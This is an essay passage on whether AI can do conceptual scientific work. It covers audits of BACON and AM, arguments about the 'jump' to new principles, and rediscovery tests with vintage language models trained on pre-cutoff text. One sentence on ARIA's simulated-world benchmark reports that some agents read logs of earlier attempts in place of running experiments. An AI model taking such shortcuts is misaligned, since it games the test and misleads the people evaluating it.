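David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter generalised this criticism in 1992. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) summarises their argument that programs of this kind succeed because the programmers, who know the answer, include only the relevant data and arrange them so that the program's rules will easily extract the solution. People did the hard part of the discovery before the program started, by choosing the representation, meaning the terms in which to describe the problem.

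Their example is STAHLp, a program by Donald Rose and Langley that rediscovered the role of oxygen. STAHLp started from two beliefs. One, from the old theory of combustion, was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped when things burned. The other, from Joseph Priestley's experiment, was that the calx consists of mercury and a gas. Substituting the first belief into the second implies that the calx consists of itself, phlogiston and a gas. STAHLp detected this contradiction and added oxygen to the mercury side of the first belief, the repair that affected the fewest other beliefs.

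Antoine Lavoisier did not start with the two tidy beliefs that the program was given. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions, so they could not have added "oxygen" to an equation. They seldom measured the air around a reaction, and many believed that substances could dissipate into nothing, so an equation that didn't balance was not a serious problem for them. Lavoisier had to change these beliefs and habits before there was a contradiction to repair. Rose and Langley also left out awkward observations, such as the coloured fumes that nitrous acid gives off when poured on mercury, which might have led the program to a different conclusion.

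Simon's side can answer that BACON's rules are few and general. Simon and his co-authors count four kinds of rule, none of which mentions planets or gases, and BACON used them to recover the gas laws, Ohm's law, conservation of momentum and several laws of nineteenth-century chemistry. A programmer who had built in the answers would have needed different rules for each law. Being given the variables also helps the program less than it seems to. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes an earlier version that could identify irrelevant variables and ignore them. If Kepler had been considering ten quantities, there would have been only 45 pairs to try. A computer can try those very quickly, but it cannot pick a quantity that isn't on the list.

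However, BACON could itself add some quantities to the list. In one experiment it received the accelerations of pairs of blocks joined by a spring. When block A was paired with B, C, D and E, the ratios of the accelerations were 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80. BACON stored these numbers as a property of the four blocks. It then paired B with C, D and E, and got 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50. Each of these is 0.833 times the number already stored for the other block, so the property predicted new measurements as well as recording the first ones. Physicists call this property mass. BACON did a small piece of conceptual work by introducing a quantity that nobody had put in the table, although its programmers had told it that the blocks were interchangeable and that accelerations were the thing to measure.

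The other evidence is an experiment in which Qin and Simon gave 14 students the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers were (*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*). Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They mostly searched through possible functions, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. With so few students, the true success rate could be anywhere from about one in ten to a little over half, but even one in ten would show that finding the law from the data does not require genius.

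Both sides can cite this experiment as support. Simon can say that ordinary problem solving is enough to get from the data to the law, and that BACON does it in roughly the way people do. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter can say that if students who don't know they are looking at planets can find the law, that step cannot be what took Kepler twenty years. Both are right, because they are talking about different steps. The critics show that finding a law in a prepared table is evidence only about the last step, but not that preparing the table is beyond a machine, and the example of the blocks' masses suggests that a machine can do parts of it. Simon's evidence, in turn, does not show how Kepler worked in the years before he had the answer. Langley and Zytkow admit that BACON's detailed behaviour differs from that of Ohm, Coulomb, Black and others whose laws it recovered.

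Simon and his co-authors also conceded that neither BACON nor AM, the mathematical program described below, had found anything unknown to science. They wrote that until such a program did, a critic could always claim that its programmers had implicitly supplied the knowledge, and that no formal procedure they knew of could settle the matter. AI systems have since found new things, including the October reaction. Programmers can't have supplied an answer that was unknown, but they may still have supplied the question and the terms, so new discoveries need an audit as much as old ones do.

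### AM and what its author built in

Douglas Lenat's AM, which he described in 1977, had a vaguer task than BACON. It had to find interesting mathematical concepts and conjectures, and its only data were examples it made itself. It started with definitions from elementary set theory, such as "set" and "union", and created new concepts by combining, generalising and specialising old ones. If examples of a concept were very easy to find, AM narrowed it, and if they were very hard to find, AM broadened it. It scored each concept for interest and worked next on whatever scored highest.

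After about an hour of computing time, AM had arrived at the natural numbers and arithmetic. It had singled out the primes, the numbers with only two divisors, and conjectured that every number is a product of primes in just one way. It had also reached Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM then began to study numbers with unusually many factors for their size. Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied these numbers, though AM's work on them at first looked new.

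AM came much closer to conceptual work than BACON did, because it chose its own questions. But it also started with more material to audit. Simon and his co-authors counted 115 starting concepts and hundreds of rules for finding concepts and judging their interest. They looked for signs that Lenat had tailored these to the results and concluded that in general he had not. They had a stake in that conclusion, because AM was a main example in their own argument.

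Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna disagreed in 1984, arguing that Lenat's published descriptions did not match what the program did and that some of its important steps depended on special-purpose code. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that year with a different explanation of why AM had worked. Their explanation is more useful to an auditor than either the accusation or a denial. AM's concepts were short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and it made new concepts partly by altering that code. Lisp resembles elementary mathematics closely enough that a small random alteration often produces something mathematically meaningful. For example, one piece of code checks whether two lists are identical by comparing them item by item. Without the item comparison, it checks only whether the lists have the same length, which is very nearly the idea of number.

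So the most valuable thing AM received was its notation, which an auditor who only looked for hidden answers would have missed. The notation also helps explain why AM ran out of good ideas. Once it had moved away from the mathematics that Lisp expresses briefly, changes to the code were much less likely to mean anything. An auditor should therefore test the effect of the notation by giving the system the same problem in a less convenient form. For example, BACON would have failed to find Snell's law if it had been given angles instead of sines.

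### The easy problem, the hard problem and the jump

Battleday and Gershman bring the 1992 argument up to date. They define the "easy problem" of AI for science as optimising something that people have already specified, with fixed kinds of input and output and a measure of success. The "hard problem" is to come up with the problem, which involves deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it should obey, and revising both when the work goes badly. "Easy" refers to the form of the problem, since solving one can take years of engineering. Their distinction is close to the one between execution and conceptual work, but they emphasise that the hard problem also arises outside great revolutions, since any first-year graduate student deciding what to work on faces it.

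Their examples are useful checks on how much of the conceptual work people had already done. AI Feynman, a 2020 program that recovers physical formulas from tables of data, rediscovered Newton's law of gravity from the masses and positions of two objects. But the table also had a column for the gravitational constant, which only someone who already knew the law would think to include.

For AlphaFold 2, people did new conceptual work. The old protein-folding problem was to explain the physical process by which a chain of amino acids folds. AlphaFold's designers set out to predict only the final shape, which let them use an enormous amount of data on related proteins that is little help in explaining how folding happens. AlphaFold 2 then cut the average error from about 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, accurate enough for biologists to use. A forecaster who credits all of this success to the network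 will expect too much of the next network, unless somebody restates the next problem equally well.

Battleday and Gershman thought in 2024 that only people could solve the hard problem. That now looks too strong, at least for modest conceptual work of the kind a graduate student does. In the more likely account of the October reaction, the system was given a broad brief and chose the target itself.

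In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues for a more specific limit. The paper starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to a friend, in which a theory begins with experience, jumps to axioms, and then proceeds by logic to consequences that people can check. Zahavy claims that language models can do the logic but cannot make the jump.

Zahavy's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Induction, or generalising from data, can lead to a new theory when the data contradict the current one, but when Einstein began in 1907 there were hardly any such data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, as Newton's theory requires. Mercury strayed slightly from its predicted orbit, but astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet. A machine that learns by reducing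 its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from. Deduction cannot supply a theory's axioms, because it starts from them. That leaves abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. Einstein imagined a man falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in an accelerating box, who would feel something just like gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy thinks that Einstein could do this because he could simulate physical sensations, and that a model trained on text cannot.

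Zahavy does think, however, that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions. That derivation took Einstein years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them by mistake, and it took two more years to recover from the error. All of this work is execution as defined here. So even if Zahavy's overall argument is right, much of the labour in one of the most conceptual scientific discoveries could be automated.

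His explanation of the jump is less convincing than his description of it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports two replies. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, which may not need a body. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by a mostly deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum theory, without imagining a falling man. Feynman already knew the theory he was trying to reach, so his route shows that imagined sensations aren't logically necessary, but not that anybody could have found the theory without them.

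Balani and Panda add the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts. He did this without imagining any bodily sensation, which counts against Zahavy. They also claim, wrongly, that Planck had no data to generalise from. Planck first found a formula that matched new measurements, then introduced the fixed amounts of energy when he looked for assumptions that would justify it. His case looks like fitting a formula to data, as BACON does, followed by a jump, which suggests that the two are harder to separate than Zahavy's diagram implies.

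Zahavy's "structurally incapable" also seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one discovery and its discoverer's recollections, which may have been shaped by hindsight. An AI system can write and run a simulation of a falling box, and Zahavy proposes simulated worlds as the remedy. If that remedy would work, current systems lack a component that somebody may build.

### Physics running through history in reverse

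The broadest of these arguments is about the direction of AI for science. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) divide the history of physics into three rough stages. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles, without laws. Kepler and others then found equations that fitted the data, and later physicists such as Newton and Einstein found principles from which equations follow. Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI has gone through the first two stages in reverse order. Programs such as BACON first produced equations, while the most celebrated recent systems, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict very well without providing a readable law.

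They sort discoveries into three categories. Category A covers new solutions and predictions, B new equations and laws, and C new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. In their table of examples, the box for AI discoveries in category C has only a question mark.

AI's apparent decline from the level of Kepler to that of the Babylonians is partly an illusion, because it disappears if we compare only new results. BACON recovered known laws from tables that people had prepared, whereas AlphaFold predicts structures that nobody knew. Shalyt and colleagues also say that the trend reflects what people have chosen to build rather than a law of AI.

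They attribute the empty box to a lack of judgment rather than a lack of creativity. They see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, and cite recent mathematical results in which AI systems made unexpected choices, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found by Anthropic's Fable model. New ideas are easy to come by if a system can generate enough of them, but the ability to judge which ones are worth working out is scarce. The best physicists have a feeling for this that they rarely write down, so models have had little to learn it from.

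### Whether forming concepts is itself a kind of search

If the missing skill is choosing well among many ideas, a machine might be able to do it through search or pattern recognition on a large enough scale. Simon always held a version of this view. He and his co-authors thought that revolutionary science resembles a novice's work more than an expert's, because nobody has reliable methods in new territory and everyone falls back on trial and error. If so, conceptual work differs from execution mainly in requiring a larger search with less guidance.

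Some evidence supports this. Langley and Zytkow describe a successor to BACON called FAHRENHEIT, which also looked for the limits of a law. BACON treated a law about mixing hot and cold liquids as true at every temperature, but the law fails once something freezes or boils. FAHRENHEIT kept doubling the size of its steps until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the gap until it located the boundary. It found by routine search what people had to supply to BACON. In current physics, Shalyt and colleagues describe software that starts from a description of how particles behave at low energies and searches for deeper theories that would produce that behaviour. The software automates part of choosing a theory's symmetries and fields, which used to depend on insight.

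Battleday and Gershman accept that conceptual breakthroughs may in a sense be patterns that a powerful enough system could find, but they reply that something has to tell the system which patterns are interesting, important or useful. People need this guidance too. As Battleday and Gershman point out, a graduate student learns from an advisor which problems matter and which explanations count. For a typical doctoral thesis, somebody else supplied the question, the methods, the equipment and often the standard for being finished, yet we don't usually conclude that the student can't do science. A fair assessment would compare what the machine received with what a person in the same position would have received.

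The argument from search shows that there is probably no barrier in principle to automating conceptual work. It doesn't show that the search would take a practical amount of computation, which a forecaster needs to know. BACON needed to form three quantities to find Kepler's law. Nobody can say how many candidate principles a machine would have to examine to find one like Einstein's, or how much computation it would need to reject the bad ones, so any guess about how many ideas are still missing is uncertain too. Experiments on models trained without any material on relativity should tell us more about whether the jump is possible than further argument would.

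In the meantime, audits of successive systems are a reasonable way to measure progress. If people supplied seven items one year and four the next, for discoveries of similar quality, the systems are doing more of the conceptual work. The count is crude because a good question may matter more than all the other items combined, so the auditor should also record which items the systems took over.

### Two contested claims from 2026

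In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, at least one item in the audit, the hints, is much larger than a reader of the announcement would guess. Knowing that a particular system deserves attention can be most of the work in a field with far more candidates than anyone can study.

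But the group's statement doesn't settle what Claude contributed. An auditor would need to know what the group shared, when, and whether it reached the model that did the work, since information from one user's conversation doesn't normally pass into another's. They would then list the findings Anthropic announced and cross out those the group had already shared with that model. They should do the same with anything Anthropic's scientists contributed, because the company chose the project and the data and has an obvious interest in the answer. Whatever remains is the most Claude can have contributed. Claude did some conceptual work if that includes a mechanism the group had missed, but only execution if it is a tidier analysis of the group's own idea.

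The same question of credit arises for the quantum gravity preprint that Chandrasekaran wrote with GPT-6 Astra. A theoretical project like this has no laboratory, so nearly everything the model received, apart from its training, is in the conversation. A complete audit is therefore possible if the whole record is available. The auditor would check who chose the problem, proposed the framework, noticed when a calculation had gone wrong, and decided that the argument was finished.

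The paper's subject is a poor guide here. Quantum gravity sounds like category C, but Shalyt and colleagues put the first exact solution of Einstein's equations closer to category A, despite its profound consequences, because it solved a problem within an existing framework. The number of ideas that came from the model is also a poor guide. Suppose the model proposed ten directions and the physicist rejected nine. Every idea in the final paper could then be the model's, but the physicist chose which one to pursue, and Shalyt and colleagues think that judgement is the skill AI lacks most. An expert can supply it just by responding enthusiastically to one suggestion and ignoring the rest, so the auditor has to read the discarded parts of the conversation as carefully as the parts that reached the preprint.

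## Testing whether a machine can repeat a discovery without knowing the answer

In a rediscovery test, an experimenter gives a system only what people knew before some discovery and checks whether the system reaches it. The test controls the inputs beforehand, whereas an input audit examines a discovery after the event. Grading should be easier than for an open problem because the experimenter already has the answer. Keeping the answer from the system is difficult, because any ordinary language model is trained on many accounts of relativity, evolution and DNA.

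### Hassabis's proposal and the Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described the best-known version of this test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, he suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

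The cutoff year strongly affects what a pass would show. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy thinks language models can't jump to that principle, but a model trained on everything published by then would already have read it. The model would only have to derive general relativity from there, which Zahavy thinks it could plausibly do, so a pass with a 1911 cutoff wouldn't prove him wrong. A pass with a 1906 cutoff would come much closer, because Einstein hadn't yet published the principle.

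David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues turned the idea into a protocol in 2026 and called it the Einstein Test. In the retrospective part, a committee of experts picks a breakthrough, assembles what people knew before it and removes everything later. The system can train on this material before it receives a problem that puzzled scientists of the time. It can also request experiments. A team of experts supplies the data if scientists of the period had or could have obtained them, and otherwise tells the system the experiment wasn't feasible. The run ends when the system submits an answer or stops without one. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

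In the prospective part, a system (ideally one that has passed the retrospective part) gets all current knowledge and must find something new in a chosen field. Benrimoh and colleagues think success with old discoveries could predict success with new ones. They leave the number of breakthroughs, the time limits and the choice of experts to whoever runs the test.

Letting the system ask for experiments improves on BACON, which had to use the table its programmers gave it. But it also creates another way for the answer to leak. If the system asks vaguely for more data on falling bodies, an assistant who knows general relativity has to decide what to send, and may send the useful data without meaning to help.

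### How to run the test

The experimenter first chooses a cutoff date and collects text from before it. A model trained only on such text is called a vintage language model, a phrase from the AI researcher Owain Evans. Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1900 would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cautions that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question.

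Old text is hard to date accurately. A library may list a book under 1925 although the scanned copy has a preface from 1960. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) lists faulty dates, later introductions and later footnotes as ways modern knowledge can get into a corpus. Even a tiny error rate is a problem. If 0.01% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) came from after the cutoff, the corpus would contain 26 million modern tokens, or roughly 200 books. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a Classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, a language model sorted the books by date. This makes a large library manageable, but any mistakes by the sorting model end up in the corpus.

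Older text-recognition software makes many mistakes with scanned historical print. Newer software built on language models makes fewer, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

After training on the corpus, a model can only continue a text, so experimenters usually train it further to answer questions. Levine and colleagues took examples for this from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to rate their model's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the list style of modern websites. If a modern model can pass on its style this way, it might also pass on ideas.

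Next, the experimenter decides which observations to show the model, and hindsight can distort the test most at this step. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* notes that many physicists, including Michelson himself, kept the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects, although the result now looks like an obvious pointer to special relativity. Suppose physicists in 1900 had twenty unexplained results, of which three turned out to matter. There are 1,140 ways to choose three results from twenty, so an experimenter who shows the model only the three that mattered has already solved much of the problem for it.

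One remedy is to use problems chosen by people of the period. In a lecture in April 1900, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics: the ether's undetectable motion and a failure in the theory of how energy spreads among molecules. An experimenter who gives a model those two problems is relying on a judgement made in 1900, but picking Kelvin's list still involves some hindsight, since people remember it partly because it turned out so well.

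The experimenter should also fix the grading rule before seeing any answers, because graders can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a preprint by researchers at Yale and elsewhere, who re-examined 250 answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained genuine physics errors. Problems with the rest included ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and graders who rejected correct responses. Graders would probably misjudge a vintage model more often, because it might express a correct theory in terms that no modern physicist uses.

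The opposite error is to accept an empty answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines the common requirement that the variables in a simplified description of a changing system predict their own future. A description that replaces every state with zero meets this requirement perfectly, because it always predicts zero and is always right. It passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. When the description also had to preserve quantities chosen in advance, it failed every time. In a rediscovery test, graders could try their scoring rule on plausible but meaningless Victorian-style answers before using it on the model's answers.

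Finally, the test needs controls. Experimenters can ask the vintage model about famous events after its cutoff, which will reveal some leakage. They can also test a modern model of the same size, whose training text included the answer, to see whether a model that small can state the theory. If the vintage model fails, they can add hints one at a time until it succeeds, to measure how much help it needs.

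### talkie-1930

Levine and colleagues released talkie-1930 in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on the 260 billion tokens mentioned above, which come from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They raise Hassabis's question in their announcement but don't answer it. The tests they report measure more basic abilities, which a model would need before it could discover anything.

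To see how much training on old text hurts performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. The researchers suspect that the rest of the gap comes from poor text recognition and the subjects old books cover.

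There is good evidence that text recognition quality affects how efficiently models learn. Models trained on the output of conventional recognition software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions people had typed out. Automatically correcting the most common errors raised this to 70%. A vintage model can therefore fail because it learned physics from garbled pages, a problem Einstein did not have.

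The programming test is the closest the announcement comes to testing discovery, since no computer language existed in 1930. The vintage models saw a few example Python programs and had 100 attempts at each exercise in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They did far worse than modern models but improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the exercise supplied a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and asked for a function to decode the message. The model copied the original function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

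Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but in 100 attempts, a model that copies an example with random variations will sometimes change the right character by luck. Counting the wrong edits would help distinguish understanding from luck. Luck would be unlikely if the model changed the plus to a minus far more often than it made other changes to the same line.

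Leakage is easier to demonstrate. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a program that looked for word sequences indicating that a text was written after 1930. Even so, the model could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name three of his New Deal laws. It dated two of them to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Science and Technology Daily reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

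The garbled dates suggest that leakage would be hard to spot by eye. A model trained on a few stray sentences about relativity might produce a confused, half-right version of the theory, but so would a model making a promising first attempt at discovering it. A filter that searches for modern words could also miss leaked text, because a footnote from 1950 can explain an idea in words that were common in 1900.

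### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has come much closer to running Hassabis's test. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has about 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He gave it four physics challenges aimed at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. One concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and another was Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift.

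The model failed most of the time, according to Science and Technology Daily. Its answers sounded like reasonable physics, but mostly imitated phrases from old texts without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related. Its best answer was on the photoelectric effect, where it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. The newspaper considers this close to the idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it further.

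The model may have taken the idea of pulses from the physicist George Stokes, who argued in the 1890s that X-rays consist of a great many independent pulses in the ether. His theory was well known, so it may well have been in the training text. In that case, the model was repeating an old idea about X-rays in answer to a question about light, and only a reader who knows about photons would take it for a step towards them. Searching the training text for similar sentences before giving the model credit would be an easy precaution.

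An experimenter who describes the lift to the model has supplied most of the discovery, because imagining this accelerating box led Einstein to his principle about gravity. An auditor would list the lift as a hint, since Einstein had to think of it himself. If the model had passed, it would have shown only that it could draw the conclusion from the lift.

The failures show even less, because Hla's model is so small. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. That comes to about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for Hla's model, 2 × 10²² for talkie and 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was too unreliable to trust with a physics problem, and Hla's model was trained with less than a seven-hundredth as much computation.

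Hla has also released a version with a later cutoff. *GPT-1905*, which he published as mhla, describes a model of the same size trained on about 40 billion tokens of text. Its cutoff falls after Max Planck's early work but before special relativity and the photon. The extra five years make the photoelectric challenge easier, because Planck had by then proposed his fixed amounts of energy. However, the corpus consists of English-language books and American newspapers, while Planck, Einstein and many of the physicists Einstein read published mainly in German, so it lacks many of the papers that mattered.

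### Vintage models since April 2026

Levine and colleagues said in April that they were training a model comparable to GPT-3, and The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gave summer 2026 as the target. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest vintage models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If they are right, the corpus will allow much stronger tests than any so far, but people before 1931 wrote too little to train a model as strong as today's best systems.

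The main addition since then is TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Its paper, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), compares how well vintage models predict text from before and after their cutoffs, measured in bits per byte (higher is worse).

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base version) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
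| TypewriterLM (base version) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900, from Hla (base version) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

A sharp rise in prediction error at the cutoff suggests that little later text got into the training data. But a small rise doesn't prove leakage, since a weak model such as TimeCapsuleLLM predicts text from both before and after the cutoff badly. Average error is also too coarse a measure for a rediscovery test, because two hundred stray books would hardly change it, and a single page could reveal the theory.

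### Cheaper substitutes

Training a strong vintage model is expensive, so several groups have tried to hide the answer from modern models instead. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their fields' technical terms and asks a model to solve them. This method can test the best current systems, even though they have certainly read about the discoveries, as long as they don't recognise them in the puzzles.

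An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows how much recognition might matter. A 20-billion-parameter model was given two rival explanations and had to choose which was a reinterpretation, meaning a theory that makes the same predictions with less structure. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory. The model answered each question twelve times under each condition, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

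| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that, on these episodes, the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the theories. The disguise failed to hide relativity because the formula 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever letters are used. This is a serious problem for disguised tests in general, because the most famous discoveries have the most recognisable mathematics.

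Memory can't explain the drop on the invented episodes, though. They have no history for the model to have read, yet disguising them cut its accuracy from 83% to 25%, a larger drop than on the three historical episodes together, where it fell from 89% to 64%. Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones probably makes a problem harder to think about. A model can fail a disguised test for this reason alone, so the 39-point drop overstates the effect of memory, perhaps by a lot. Five episodes and one small model aren't enough to determine by how much.

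Another substitute uses ordinary papers that few people remember. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 17,000 papers from eight fields and identified, for each, two earlier papers whose ideas it combined. A model reads summaries of the two earlier papers and tries to predict the main insight of the later one. A second model scores how similar the prediction is to the real insight on a scale of 1 to 10. These scores matched the average ratings of two PhD students fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.761 over 60 predictions.

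Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 4.75 on average, meaning it usually got the topic right but missed the main point. Google's much larger gemini-3-pro scored about the same. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model for this task, and its scores rose to 34% above gemini-3-pro's. Although they trained it only on papers about language technology, it improved in the other fields too.

He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out the choice of which papers to combine. A field with 10,000 relevant papers has about 50 million pairs, and the model is given the right one. Leakage is also possible. Every test paper had to be newer than July 2023, but that cutoff applies only to the models' extra training. The models came out in 2025, and their original training may have included many of the test papers. Still, scores near 4.75 suggest that the models had not memorised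 the answers.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on discoveries too recent for them to know. Something like this happened in early 2025, when Google's Co-Scientist explained how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its explanation matched one that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had reached but not yet published. *New Scientist* then reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had already described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. The system therefore had a smaller step left to make than it first appeared, although that step was new.

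Tests can also use simulated worlds instead of historical discoveries. Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. Science and Technology Daily reports that the model learned from the data but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. ARIA (2026), a British public research agency, puts AI agents into simulated worlds and asks them to work out the hidden rules. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of running new experiments, so leakage is possible even in a new world. One of ARIA's two benchmarks reports the best of three runs. A system that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent runs 78% of the time, so forecasters should check whether a score is the success rate for a single run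 or for the best of several.

### What a pass or a failure would show

The experiments so far have mostly produced failures, which are weak evidence about stronger systems. To use invented numbers, suppose an estimator thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods, at full scale, could make discoveries like Einstein's. A small vintage model would rarely pass in either case, perhaps 5% of the time if the methods are good enough and 1% if they aren't, so its failure would lower the estimate only to 49%. If a larger model would pass 50% of the time when the methods are good enough, and still 1% when they aren't, its failure would lower the estimate to 34%.

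A pass by the small model would be much more informative, raising the estimate to 83%. But if there is also a 10% chance that leaked text gives the answer away and produces a pass regardless of the model's ability, the same pass raises the estimate only to 57%. Cleaning the corpus therefore mainly makes a pass more informative, while using a bigger model does the same for a failure.

Hints from the experimenter have much the same effect as leaked text, and they are harder to find because they can occur without anyone making a mistake. For example, an experimenter might show a model the photoelectric effect, the Michelson–Morley experiment and the orbit of Mercury. These facts all date from before 1900, so the filters will not flag them. Only a record of how the experimenter chose those facts and what they left out would reveal the help.

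Selection on success will matter more as these tests become popular. If ten teams each have a 5% chance of a false pass, there is a 40% chance that at least one team gets one, and people will hear about that result. Teams could reduce this problem by registering their cutoff, prompts and grading rule in advance and publishing every run.

### Whether repeating a discovery counts

*AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a physicist's article in Science 2.0, argues that predicting a new result carries more weight than explaining a known one. General relativity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 seconds of arc per century, without being adjusted to fit it. Astronomers had known about the drift for decades, so physicists still wanted a new prediction. The theory also predicted the bending of starlight by the Sun, which observers confirmed during the 1919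 eclipse. On this view, a machine that rediscovers relativity has only explained known results.

The objection concerns evidence for a theory, while a rediscovery test is meant to provide evidence about a machine. We already know that the sun bends starlight, but a model whose training text stops in 1911 would have to predict it. The size of the bending would also be a good basis for grading, because in 1911 Einstein published a prediction of 0.83 seconds of arc, about half the correct value of 1.75. A model could copy 0.83 from its training text but would have to work out 1.75, unless the corpus accidentally included later text, such as a newspaper from 1919.

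A stronger form of the objection is that whoever sets a rediscovery test picks a question that somebody went on to answer, using ideas that were within reach at the time. Scientists of the period did not know which questions could be answered that way. In 1905 several leading physicists were trying to explain all mass as an effect of electromagnetism, and that programme failed. Giving a model only the question Einstein answered does not test whether it would have pursued the failed programme instead.

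Experimenters could test some of this judgement too. They could give the model ten problems that occupied physicists in 1905, including several that led nowhere, with enough computing time to pursue only two, and score its choices as well as its solutions. The score would still be uncertain after one run, because a model that picked two problems at random would pick any particular one 20% of the time.

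## Rating unsolved problems before anyone solves them

A rediscovery test can only use questions that somebody has already answered. If a problem really is open, there is no answer to leak into a model's training text, and whoever picks it can't favour questions that turned out well. But once somebody solves it, any judgement of how hard it was is subject to hindsight bias. Raters therefore need to record and date their judgements before the first attempt.

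Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran into this difficulty with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of them, according to *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*. The problem was about hypergraphs, which are networks where one link can join several points. In July 2026 Epoch removed it because, "in hindsight", it was not notable enough (change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, 2026). Epoch may be right, but a reader can't tell whether the problem was always minor or only seemed minor after a model solved it. The removal also takes one AI success out of the count.

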